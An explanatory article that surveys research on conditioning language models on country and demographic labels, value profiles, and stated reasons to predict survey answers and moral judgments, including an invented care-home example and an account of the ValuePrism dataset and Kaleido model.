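# Conditioning language models on explicit values, duties and cultural reasoning

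## Predicting judgments from labels, values and reasons

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate how people would answer a question. Social scientists use these estimates to try out surveys and simulate economic games. AI developers also want to know whether a model reflects the range of views among its users. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives the example of a Californian voter who wants a forecast for a ballot measure that pollsters have not covered in depth.

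Without information about the people it is answering for, a model gives the answers its training made likely. To change those answers, researchers condition the model on information about a person or group, supplied in the prompt or in training. This information is usually demographic, such as country, age, sex, education, class or religion. The simplest version across countries, cultural prompting, instructs the model to answer as an average person from a named country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports that this moves the model's answers only part of the way toward those of the country's people. Other researchers include what people value, and sometimes why they judge as they do, hoping that this will generalize better to cases no survey has covered.

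### What a model can learn about people

A label is the easiest information to supply, and it identifies whom the model is supposed to represent. But as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, it does not explain why people in the group hold their beliefs. The model has to infer those reasons from associations learned in training, which may be accurate or may be stereotypes. Abels and colleagues make a similar criticism, calling demographic attributes indirect proxies for the values behind people's answers.

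Past answers are better evidence because they record what people chose. Researchers show them to the model as examples, known as demonstrations. But each answer depends on the question and the options offered, so respondents cannot pick a view that the questionnaire left out.

The third kind of information is a value profile, a description in words or scores of what a person or group values. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes getting one by asking the person directly or by having a language model summarize the person's past answers. A summary cannot contain more information about the person than the answers it is based on, so any advantage it has over them in a comparison must come from its form, for instance because a short description is easier to inspect or to apply elsewhere. A profile from a separate questionnaire can add new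 information.

Reasons are more specific than values. A reason connects a value to a particular judgment, often by way of a belief about the facts.

### Two towns with the same record

A record of people's opinions can leave out their reasons. Suppose that all the adults in two invented towns, Aldmoor and Brackwater, answer a survey question about whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home. In each town, 700 of the 1,000 adults say it is wrong and 300 say it is not. Aldmoor's 700 believe that children owe their parents care and may not hand the job to strangers. Brackwater's 700 do not believe this, but they have heard about understaffed homes and expect a parent to suffer neglect in one.

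The survey asked for answers and not for reasons, so the two records are identical: 70% "wrong", 30% "not wrong". Now suppose the home in question is excellent and the parent wants to go. Most objectors in Aldmoor should hold their ground, since good care from strangers is still care from strangers, although some may feel that a parent who asks to go has released the child from the duty. In Brackwater the objection has lost its basis. With made-up but plausible figures for the new question, the towns look like this:

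| Town | Condemn the move, first question | Reason of those who condemn it | Condemn the move when the home is excellent and the parent wants to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldmoor | 70% | Children owe their parents care | 60% |
| Brackwater | 70% | The care is probably poor | 10% |

A model that has only the 70/30 record must give both towns the same forecast. If it forecasts 35%, it is off by 25 points for each town. Any other shared forecast between 10% and 60% only shifts error from one town to the other, and a forecast outside that range increases the total error. A larger model would do no better, because the inputs are the same.

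The arithmetic behind the example is short. Write x for a question, y for an answer, g for a group and r for a reason, and assume that people who share a reason respond alike wherever they live. Then

P(y | x, g) = Σ P(r | g) · P(y | x, r), with the sum running over all reasons r.

Aldmoor and Brackwater have different mixes of reasons, P(r | g), but their totals happen to match on the first question. The totals differ on the second question because excellent care changes P(y | x, r) for people who doubted the care but hardly changes it for people who believe in the duty.

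A model may not need stated reasons. The town's name might be enough, if the model has read that people in Aldmoor take duties to parents seriously. One more past answer might also be enough, because the two records would have differed if the survey had asked whether adult children must look after a sick parent. So the case for stated values rests on the empirical assumption that labels indicate the reasons too vaguely and that the available past answers often don't reveal them.

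The example also shows a limit of value profiles. Brackwater's objection rests on a belief about care homes, which a list of its people's values would not include. A model told only that they prize a parent's welfare could predict their answer to the second question, which states that the home is excellent. It would struggle with the first, which requires knowing what they think care homes are like.

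Wu and Bodhwani use the term distributional pluralism for the aim of reproducing how often each answer occurs in a population. They argue that achieving this does not show that a model has recovered people's reasons, which requires evidence about the reasons themselves. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) make the same point about single verdicts in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. A person may condemn an act as a breach of trust while a model condemns it as disrespectful, and their shared verdict does not guarantee that they will agree on the next case. Machidon and colleagues also treat a model's stated rationale as something it expressed, not necessarily what produced its answer. People's stated reasons call for some of the same caution, since a resident of Aldmoor may cite duty because it is respectable to do so.

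If we already know how many people in Aldmoor condemn care homes, their reasons add nothing to that answer. Reasons become useful when something changes, so tests of value profiles depend heavily on what the researchers held out from fitting and used only for testing.

### Kinds of unfamiliar case

A test case can be unfamiliar in at least four respects:

- It may pose a new question. The model has Aldmoor's answers about care homes and must predict what the same people think of hiring a live-in nurse.
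- It may concern a new person, someone in Aldmoor whose answers played no part in fitting.
- It may concern a new group, such as a third town that nobody has surveyed.
- It may present a new kind of situation. A model fitted to survey items about family life must predict verdicts on, say, an employee who hides a colleague's mistake.

Wu and Bodhwani stress that holding out questions tests a different ability from holding out groups, and that later survey dates and unseen combinations of attributes are further tests. Jo distinguishes unseen questions on a familiar topic from questions on an unseen topic, asking, for example, whether training on opinions about the environment helps predict opinions about religion. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) also treats unseen subpopulations, question topics, survey rounds and survey families as distinct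 forms of generalization.

The boundaries are blurry in practice. A newly worded question can be close in substance to one in the training data. A model trained on answers about duties to a sick parent, for example, has nearly seen the answers about duties to a frail one. A person may be absent from the training data, but the test is much easier if the prompt includes ten of that person's past answers than if it includes none. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that benchmarks with different names can draw on the same survey.

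Cases also differ in whether the target is one person's answer or a group judgment, meaning the distribution or average of a group's answers. Good individual predictions add up to a good group prediction if they are kept as probabilities and the individuals are a representative sample. A model can predict the group well without predicting individuals well, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge about their own method, which targets whole populations. In Aldmoor, a model that gives every resident a 70% chance of answering "wrong" matches the town's distribution of answers perfectly but cannot tell any two residents apart. If it must give one answer per resident, its best choice is "wrong" every time, and adding up those answers would then predict that everyone in town condemns care homes.

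Errors can cancel between groups as well. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally sized groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall result, 50%, correctly.

### Surveys and theories of values

Many of the human answers in this field come from the World Values Survey, which has interviewed national samples in almost 120 societies since 1981. It asks about beliefs and values on topics including family, religion, work, politics and tolerance. The seventh round, which ran from 2017 to 2022, set an effective sample of 1,200 people for most countries and relied mainly on face-to-face interviews. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points for a 50% share, so a model's prediction that is two points off the survey result may still match the true share in the population.

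One of its questions comes close to the care-home example. *It is children duty to take care of ill parent (Q38)* (2023), an entry in the data catalog of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), gives the raw German counts. Of 1,528 people, 730 agreed or agreed strongly that children have this duty, 553 disagreed to some degree, 230 took neither side, and 15 had no answer. The counts do not show why the 553 disagreed. They may think that care is the state's job, that parents should not burden their children, or something else.

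The Inglehart–Welzel map, by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, condenses the survey's answers into two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how "autonomous from kinship obligations" people are in planning their lives, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). This second dimension is directly relevant to Aldmoor's kind of objection but much less relevant to Brackwater's.

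In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as conformity and tradition close together and conflicting values such as tradition and stimulation on opposite sides. Attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions or objects. If Schwartz is right that values are more general, we have a theoretical reason to expect them to help with unfamiliar cases.

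Predicting what somebody will say about a care home takes more than their ranking of ten values. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that one must also know whether a value bears on an action at all (its relevance) and whether it supports or opposes the action (its valence). Benevolence clearly bears on the care home, but it could support either side.

Moral foundations theory originally proposed five moral concerns that occur across cultures in varying strength: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality, meaning the same treatment for everyone, and proportionality, meaning rewards that match contributions, for a total of six concerns. A person can care about both kinds of fairness or neither, so a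 low score on one does not imply a high score on the other.

### Measures of success

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match people's answers. Guessing "not wrong" for everyone in Brackwater gives an accuracy of 0.9 on the second care-home question. The same method gives 0.7 on the first question, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how often the most common answer occurs.

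Mean absolute error is the average size of the prediction errors, ignoring their direction. Abels and colleagues apply it to countries by dividing the gap between a country's predicted and observed average answers by the length of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a prediction of 3.4 against a true average of 3.0 gives 0.4 divided by 4, or 0.1. Because their measure compares only averages, it can't distinguish a country where everyone answers 3 from one split evenly between 1 and 5.

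Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer a person actually chose, averaged over cases. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 70% "wrong" for each resident of Aldmoor gives an average loss of 0.61 on the first question. A forecast of 90% gives 0.76, which is worse than the 0.69 from a 50% forecast. The best possible forecast without information on individuals is the true distribution, which is why Jo calls log loss a proper scoring rule. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues measure the information in a profile by how much it reduces the loss on held-out answers, for example by 0.11 if the loss falls from 0.61 to 0.50.

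Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two whole distributions. It averages the two and measures how far each lies from that average. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common. Aldmoor and Brackwater score 0 on the first care-home question and about 0.21 on the second. Some researchers report the square root instead, which would turn 0.21 into 0.46. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity and which logarithm they used.

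## Conditioning on countries and demographic groups alone

A value profile takes more effort to obtain than a country or demographic label, so it is only worth obtaining if it predicts better. Improving on the label is harder for some groups than for others. When a prompt names a country, current models place most countries fairly accurately on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They do worse with smaller groups, and for some of these the answers are less accurate with a demographic label than without one.

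### Naming a country

Cultural prompting in its usual form comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the ten survey questions behind the map, on topics such as happiness, trust, abortion, national pride and the importance of God. Each model answered first as "an average human being", then as one from each of 107 countries and territories, for example "born in Thailand and living in Thailand". It had to choose an option from the scale and give no reasons. Because a model's answers can vary with small changes in wording, the researchers repeated this with synonyms such as "typical person" and averaged the results.

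To score the answers, they converted each set of ten into two coordinates, using the same formula that places real countries on the map. A model's error for a country is the straight-line distance between the two points:

d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Without a country in the prompt, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average error from 2.42 to 1.57, but the effect varied widely. The error fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. Naming the country reduced the error for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

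Newer models are much better at this. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 40 countries. They asked for a percentage for each answer option instead of a single answer. Placing every country at the center of their map would give an average error of 0.40. The models did worse than that with no country in the prompt (0.49 to 0.62) and better with one (0.15 to 0.24). These distances are not comparable with Tao and colleagues' because the two maps have different scales.

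The remaining errors varied widely between countries (0.09 for Iran, 0.40 for Thailand), and four of the five largest were in East and Southeast Asia. The models' answers also matched surveys that were on average 4.5 to 7 years older than each country's latest, and adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely helped. In the ten countries whose values had moved in a clear direction, the typical model reproduced only about half to two thirds of the change. When a country label elicits outdated answers, the resulting predictions will be most misleading where opinion is changing.

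These cases may also be less unfamiliar to a model than they seem. The map and the survey results behind it are public and much discussed, so the model may partly be recalling them.

The results are weaker on a different questionnaire. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models 24 questions designed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which yield scores on six dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty. They collected 50 sets of answers from each model for each of six countries and added up the differences from the country's real scores. Seven of the eight models moved closer to the target countries overall, while Llama 3.1 moved further away from five of the six. The total error of DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the better models, fell from 1,037 to 792, which is still an average error of 22 points per dimension on scales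 with a midpoint of 50.

Luther and Brown single out Japan and China as difficult. Prompting reduced the models' combined error by 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but the models remained far from both countries' scores, and neither of the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to China's. Prompting increased the error for France by 14%, and every model told to answer as a French person scored closer to the United States than to France.

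### Asking for a forecast instead of a role

Some of the error comes from how researchers phrase the request. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared three ways to mention a country:

- "I am from Kenya", which describes the user.
- "Answer as if you are from Kenya", which assigns a role.
- "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?", which requests a prediction.

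Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 combinations of country and language, first by default and then with three wordings of the prompt. The score is how much the prompt reduces the distance between the model's answers and the country's, which runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 started about 0.34 away and gained 0.007 from the first wording, 0.031 from the second and 0.073 from the third. Gains rose in the same order for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained about 0.02 from each wording.

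These gains look small partly because each model had to choose one option, which cannot match a split population. Still, the comparison suggests that results from role-play prompts like Tao and colleagues' underestimate what some models have learned about a country.

The gains also varied by topic. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science, but Qwen3-235B got slightly worse on democracy and on trust in institutions. All four models gained little or nothing for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, whose people answer much as the models do by default.

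### Adding age, religion, income and more

A persona prompt describes a smaller group by combining attributes. The template in *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has eleven: country, sex, age, marital status, children, education, occupation, type of employer, income, language and religion. The model plays a person with these attributes and chooses an answer to a survey question.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tried simpler personas in Singapore. They formed 98 subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists or women aged 25 to 34, from 2,012 World Values Survey respondents there, and asked models for each subgroup's most common answer to 214 questions. GPT-4.1 got 57.4% right on the 48 subgroups reserved for testing. Seven smaller open models averaged 45.0%, which rose to 62.4% after training on the other 50 subgroups.

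That is a large gain on groups the models had not seen, but training and testing used the same questions and many of the same people. For example, a Chinese Buddhist's answers helped to set both the training target for Buddhists and the test target for Chinese Buddhists. Every subgroup also had the same most common answer on 49 of the 214 questions. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning what Singaporeans in general say, without learning how Buddhists differ from Muslims.

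Zhu and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning on 16 questions from ten countries. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers that match the survey response more likely. Before answering, the model also has to reason about how the person's attributes bear on the question and weigh each option. Without this training, the required reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 44.3% to 43.5%. Combining it with training gave 47.9%, compared with 46.2% for training with free-form reasoning.

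They then tested on new combinations of attributes, on eight new countries and on seven new questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, accuracy changed as follows:

| What was new in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of attributes | 36.2% | 49.0% |
| Country | 36.9% | 48.4% |
| Question | 34.3% | 36.3% |

Training on labels carried over well to new groups but hardly at all to new questions. Accuracy rose by 13 points on confidence in the courts, where the training data included confidence in the police, but fell by 6 points on trust in strangers, where the training data included trust in people one knows. The second pair of questions is as close in wording as the first, but people who trust their friends may well be wary of strangers. The model had apparently learned which groups give which answers to a question, and this helps with another question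 only if the groups divide on it in the same way.

On new combinations of attributes, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 48.6%, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o at 48.5%. Even with eleven attributes, the best models in this comparison got about half of the answers wrong.

### The case for labels

Demographic labels are easy to obtain because almost every survey records age, sex and education, and a census gives their frequencies for a whole population. Researchers can use these labels for people who have never answered a question about their values, so in many practical cases labels are the only option.

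Country and demographic labels also predict well where opinion follows group lines. In Tan and colleagues' data, Singaporean women aged 35 and over most often answered "very much" when asked how worried they were about war, while men of every age group most often answered "not much". Religious questions divided the subgroups most. Political affiliation similarly helps predict answers to many of the American poll questions in the OpinionQA dataset. Country labels have a good statistical basis too. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map capture about 71% of the variance between societies, and countries' positions correlate above 0.9 from one survey wave to the next.

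A less obvious advantage of a label is that it can carry information about more than values. A model that had read about understaffed care homes in Brackwater could infer from the town's name why people there object to the homes. Similarly, income helps predict how satisfied people are with their finances, whatever they value.

### Variation within groups

The most basic weakness of labels is that people who share a label still disagree. As with Aldmoor's residents, a model given only the group can do no better than predict the group's most common answer for everyone in it, though adding attributes can help by dividing the group into smaller ones.

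The map's two dimensions capture most of the differences between countries, but when Tao and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to individuals' answers, two dimensions explained only 39% of the variation. Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement within the United States using entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread out. Nearly half of the survey questions had an entropy above 1.0, while a question with answers spread almost evenly had 1.09. The trained model was less accurate on topics where people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.86.

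Zhu and colleagues discarded answers when respondents with identical profiles disagreed on a question, which removed about 9% of the samples. This improved accuracy by 1.4 points over keeping the majority answer. But the test on new combinations of attributes used the same filtered data, so it left out known cases where a profile cannot predict every respondent's answer. The filter could also detect disagreement only among the roughly one third of samples whose profile occurred more than once. For the rest, the "consensus" was one person's answer.

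In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) wrote scenarios in which a personal preference conflicts with a local custom. In one, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, but the custom is to wait for the host. The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they know the exceptions to their own customs and have a simpler picture of other countries' customs.

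Borah and colleagues also compared how often models and people chose the preference over the custom. Giving the model a participant's country, age and sex reduced the average error of OLMo from 0.28 to 0.22 and of Qwen from 0.19 to 0.15. It increased DeepSeek's from 0.09 to 0.13 and made little difference to the three other models. DeepSeek's error was lower than OLMo's and Qwen's without the persona, so the persona may have helped mainly where the default was poor. People with the same country, age and sex can hold quite different values, so Abels and colleagues built personas from values and compared them with demographic ones in ten countries.

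### Default leanings and stereotypes

Within-group variation limits how much a label can help, but it does not explain why labels made a group's predicted distribution worse in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026). The paper compares ratings from 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 43,402 ratings from 971 people whose sex, age, race and education were known. Each rating scores how offensive, polite or intimate a text is on a five-point scale. A typical prompt tells the model that it is White and 35 to 39 years old, then asks for a rating.

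The score measures how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the distribution of probabilities that the model assigns to the five options into the group's distribution. Dividing this distance by four, its largest possible value, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For example, four men rated a coarse Reddit comment about men who legislate on women's bodies. Two chose the second-lowest point on the scale and two chose the third. Given no profile, Llama 70B put 52% of its probability on the fourth point and 40% on the third, for a similarity of 0.76. When the profile described it as a man, it put most of its probability on the second and third points, and the similarity rose to 0.91.

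Such gains were not typical. Without a profile, the models already matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.047 for instruction-trained models. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) had found that older models also matched White raters better on politeness and offensiveness. Adding a profile widened the gap. For instruction-trained models, it improved the match with White people and men but worsened it with Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss, 0.087, was for Black women on offensiveness. Each text had only about six ratings, so a group's target often came from a few people, but Occhipinti and colleagues checked the group comparisons with a measure based only on the most common rating.

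The direction of the changes suggests stereotyping. Black raters rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, and a Black profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a model it was a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. On politeness, Asian raters gave below-average ratings, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings. In general, profiles moved ratings in much the same direction whichever group they named. The models' politeness ratings had started too low, so this shift improved their scores, and the improvement does not show that a model knew anything about the group.

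The problem may come more from later training than from the label. Profiles improved the match for every group in base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, although these models were less accurate to begin with.

A model's default leanings also depend on the questionnaire. GPT-4 was close to Australia and New Zealand on Tao and colleagues' ten questions, but on Hofstede's questionnaire, Luther and Brown found it closest to Iran among their six countries. A correction for "Western bias" based on one questionnaire could therefore shift answers in the wrong direction on another. Training on more survey data does not reliably make predictions equally accurate across groups. The models in Tan and colleagues' study initially predicted young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans better. Training narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted subgroups in the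 share of exact matches, but widened the gap in average error size.

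## ValuePrism and Kaleido, which list values, rights and duties for a situation

Sorensen and colleagues' *Value Kaleidoscope* introduces ValuePrism, a dataset of situations with reasons for and against acting, and Kaleido, a model trained on it to produce such reasons for new situations. Both start from the situation being judged and contain no information about any particular group judging it. Forecasting a group's judgment would also require knowing how much each reason matters to its members.

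### Three types of consideration

The approach draws on value pluralism, the philosophical view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to a single one. Sorensen and colleagues sort the considerations people bring to a decision into three types:

- Values are intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness, justice or freedom.
- Rights are entitlements or claims that people have against others or society, usually on moral or legal grounds. Some are positive, such as the right to education, and some are negative, such as the right not to be harmed.
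- Duties are moral obligations that people owe to others or to society. A duty is a reason to act whether or not one wants to, and breaking it may justify blame or guilt.

Schwartz's ten values have no entry for what children owe their parents, although tradition and benevolence come close. A duty can state Aldmoor's objection to care homes directly. ValuePrism is open-ended and contains about 12,800 differently worded duties, whereas *VALUEFLOW* (2026) draws on a fixed list of seven by the philosopher W. D. Ross.

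### How GPT-4 wrote the dataset

The situations come from queries that people typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that labels actions as good, bad or acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues kept 31,000 of the 1.3 million queries. They used a language model to discard entries that did not describe an action or were unrelated to morality, removed questions by keyword, and cut toxic and sexually explicit entries to 5% of the total.

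The situations people type to test a moral AI are unrepresentative of everyday life. The largest cluster in the dataset has 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Another 77 situations are about killing or saving mosquitoes, and 68 are about killing a bear. The dataset also includes many ordinary situations, such as using a friend's coupon or calling one's father on his birthday.

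For each situation, the researchers asked GPT-4 for all the values, rights and duties that people might consider relevant, including ones that conflict. GPT-4 explained each in one to three sentences and labeled its valence, meaning whether it supports the action, opposes it, or could do either. This produced 97,700 values, 49,000 rights and 71,600 duties, or about seven items per situation, and cost $1,043.80. One situation is driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital. The items GPT-4 listed in favor were her well-being, her right to healthcare and a duty to protect one's family. The items against were safety, respect for the law, other people's right to safety, and duties to obey the law and drive responsibly.

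Sorensen and colleagues then had three crowdworkers check each item in a tenth of the dataset. The workers judged whether an item was relevant, sensible and reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. All three approved 91% of the items and 87% of the valence labels.

Three workers rated each item, and all three approved 91% of the items. Individual workers approved 97%, and 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 is 0.91, so this is about the rate one would expect if each worker had rejected 3% of the items at random. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.04, though Sorensen and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when almost all ratings are the same. The high approval rate still makes it unlikely that many items are obviously bad, but the ratings don't identify which items are bad, because the workers rarely rejected the same ones.

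Completeness is harder to check. The workers could tick a box to add a missing value, right or duty, and did so in 0.35% of cases. When the researchers later asked a different group directly, people reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The researchers also searched the dataset for the 41 rights they had identified in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and matched all but one. The exception was protection from interference with one's privacy, family and home, although the dataset does include a right to privacy.

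### Kaleido's four tasks and its pipeline

Kaleido is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5, an open language model from Google. The standard version has 3 billion parameters, and others range from 60 million to 11 billion. It learned four tasks, which Sorensen and colleagues illustrate with telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings:

- Generation: write a consideration that bears on the situation, such as honesty.
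- Relevance: decide whether a given consideration bears on it. Honesty does, and economic well-being does not.
- Valence: decide whether the consideration supports the action, opposes it or could do either. Honesty opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being supports it.
- Explanation: write a sentence connecting the consideration to the action.

Training examples for three of the tasks come from GPT-4's output. The relevance task also needs examples of irrelevant considerations. GPT-4 had not generated any, so the researchers used items listed for other situations. Kaleido's relevance score is therefore closer to an estimate of whether GPT-4 would have listed an item than of whether a person would find it relevant.

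To produce a list for a new situation, the full system goes through these steps:

1. Generate 100 candidates, using a search that keeps the most probable outputs.
2. Score each candidate for relevance, sort them from highest to lowest and discard those below a threshold. Values, rights and duties have separate thresholds.
3. Go down the list and drop any candidate that is too close in wording or meaning to one of the same type already on it.
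4. Score the valence of the remaining items.

In a comparison on 200 situations, people preferred the standard version of Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but they seem to have favored longer lists. The standard version lists 8.2 items on average, compared with 7.0 for GPT-4. A version set to produce about 11 items won 69% of comparisons on accuracy, while one set to produce five won 32%. Switching off the relevance filter raised the standard version's wins on accuracy from 59% to 64%, although removing irrelevant items should make a list more accurate.

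Kaleido's scores change with the details of the situation, which matters for unfamiliar cases. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido rates consent as a value that could support or oppose the kiss. When the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, it rates consent as opposing the kiss. When Marco is sick, it also treats health as a relevant value that opposes the kiss. The researchers observed this in several examples but did not measure how often it works. In another small test, they wrote ten plainly good and ten plainly bad actions, and Kaleido generated no objections to the good ones and no justifications for the bad ones.

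Kaleido can make odd mistakes. For "High-fiving someone because their dog passed away", one of ten randomly chosen examples, it listed compassion and gratitude in favor of the action, apparently treating the high-five as a gesture of comfort.

### From a list to a verdict

Sorensen and colleagues also use the list to calculate a verdict. Write a for the action and v for a value, right or duty on the list. R(v | a) is the item's relevance score and V(v | a) its valence. The verdict is

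V(a) = Σ R(v | a) · V(v | a), with the sum running over all items v on the list.

Kaleido gives valence as three probabilities, one for each label. Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from that of "supports" turns them into a single number between −1 and 1. With invented scores, the calculation for lying to protect a friend's feelings looks like this:

| Item | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either | Contribution |
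|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value: honesty | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.72 |
| Value: friend's well-being | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.63 |
| Right: friend's right to the truth | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Duty: avoid hurting others | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.30 |

Honesty, for example, contributes 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.85) = −0.72. The four contributions add up to −0.19, a narrow verdict against the lie.

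Because the formula is a sum, anyone can see what drove the verdict and change it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest setting the weight to zero for any value a user does not want to count. Without the friend's right to the truth, the total becomes +0.21 and the verdict favors the lie. Halving the weight of honesty instead gives +0.17, and doubling it gives −0.91.

A sum also gives extra influence to concerns that appear more than once. Kaleido removes duplicates only within each type, so one concern can count as a value, a right and a duty. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", it listed safety as both a value and a right, along with a right to life and physical integrity, and all of these opposed the action. It also counted rule-following, law-abiding behavior and a duty to follow traffic laws against it, although driving at the speed limit is legal. Efficiency was the only item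 clearly in favor. Anyone choosing weights for a group would have to correct for this repetition.

### Comparing the scores with people's judgments

Unless a user supplies weights, the relevance scores are the only weights in the formula. To test whether the scores match human opinion, Sorensen and colleagues collected 18 ratings for each of 700 items and compared the scores with the share of people who considered each item relevant. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 depending on the model's size, and it was lowest for the largest model. The scores therefore account for at most about 10% of the variation. The test may understate the scores' quality, because GPT-4 had already listed all 700 items for their situations and the raters apparently found nearly all of them relevant, which left little variation to predict.

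A better relevance score would still not determine how to weigh values against each other. If everyone agrees that honesty bears on the lie, honesty's relevance score should be close to 1, but people may still disagree about how much honesty counts against a friend's feelings.

Kaleido does better on valence: crowdworkers accepted 92.0% of the standard version's labels, compared with 93.1% of GPT-4's. To test whole verdicts, Sorensen and colleagues applied the formula to four collections of moral judgments that Kaleido had not trained on. Delphi, the comparison model, had trained on such judgments. Accuracy was as follows:

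| Method | Social Bias Frames (online speech) | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 63.1% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Kaleido | 64.4% | 77.9% | 75.4% | 48.2% |
| Kaleido, recalibrated | 69.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Delphi | 82.9% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 78.0% |

On ETHICS and Moral Stories, Kaleido's accuracy was about 25 points higher than always choosing the most common answer would achieve. On the other two collections, it was hardly better than that baseline. Recalibration, which uses some labeled examples to fit a simple statistical model that converts Kaleido's scores into each collection's labels, added 15 points on Social Chemistry, so the scores contained useful information that the plain formula had missed. But these collections have one correct answer per item, so the results measure agreement with a general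 verdict, not differences between groups.

### Entropy as a sign of disagreement

Even without weights, the list might help predict whether people will disagree. If the reasons support different verdicts, a person's verdict depends on which reason they put first. Sorensen and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of Kaleido's verdicts, which reflects how evenly the model spreads probability over the three labels.

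In the invented example, the totals are 41% for "supports", 47% for "opposes" and 12% for "either" after multiplying each probability by its item's relevance, adding up each column and scaling the results to sum to 100%. The entropy is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three labels. A lie told just to hurt someone might get 3%, 94% and 3%, for an entropy of 0.27.

One test used MoralChoice, a set of 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) reports that entropy sorted 81% of them correctly, where guessing would get about half. The other test used Social Chemistry, which contains crowdworkers' guesses about how many people would agree with a judgment, rather than counts of actual opinions. Entropy separated near-universal estimated agreement (at least 99%) from estimated agreement by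 half or fewer with 70% accuracy.

The researchers chose the best-scoring cutoff for each dataset, 0.42 for MoralChoice and 0.74 for Social Chemistry. An entropy of 0.6 would therefore indicate disagreement in MoralChoice but agreement in Social Chemistry. Someone with a new set of questions would not know which cutoff to use.

Entropy cannot show who is on which side. It may also fail to reflect disagreements about facts. Suppose the 300 people in Brackwater who accept care homes do so because they trust the staff. Everyone in town would then agree that a parent's safety matters and counts against a bad home, but they would still disagree about the move.

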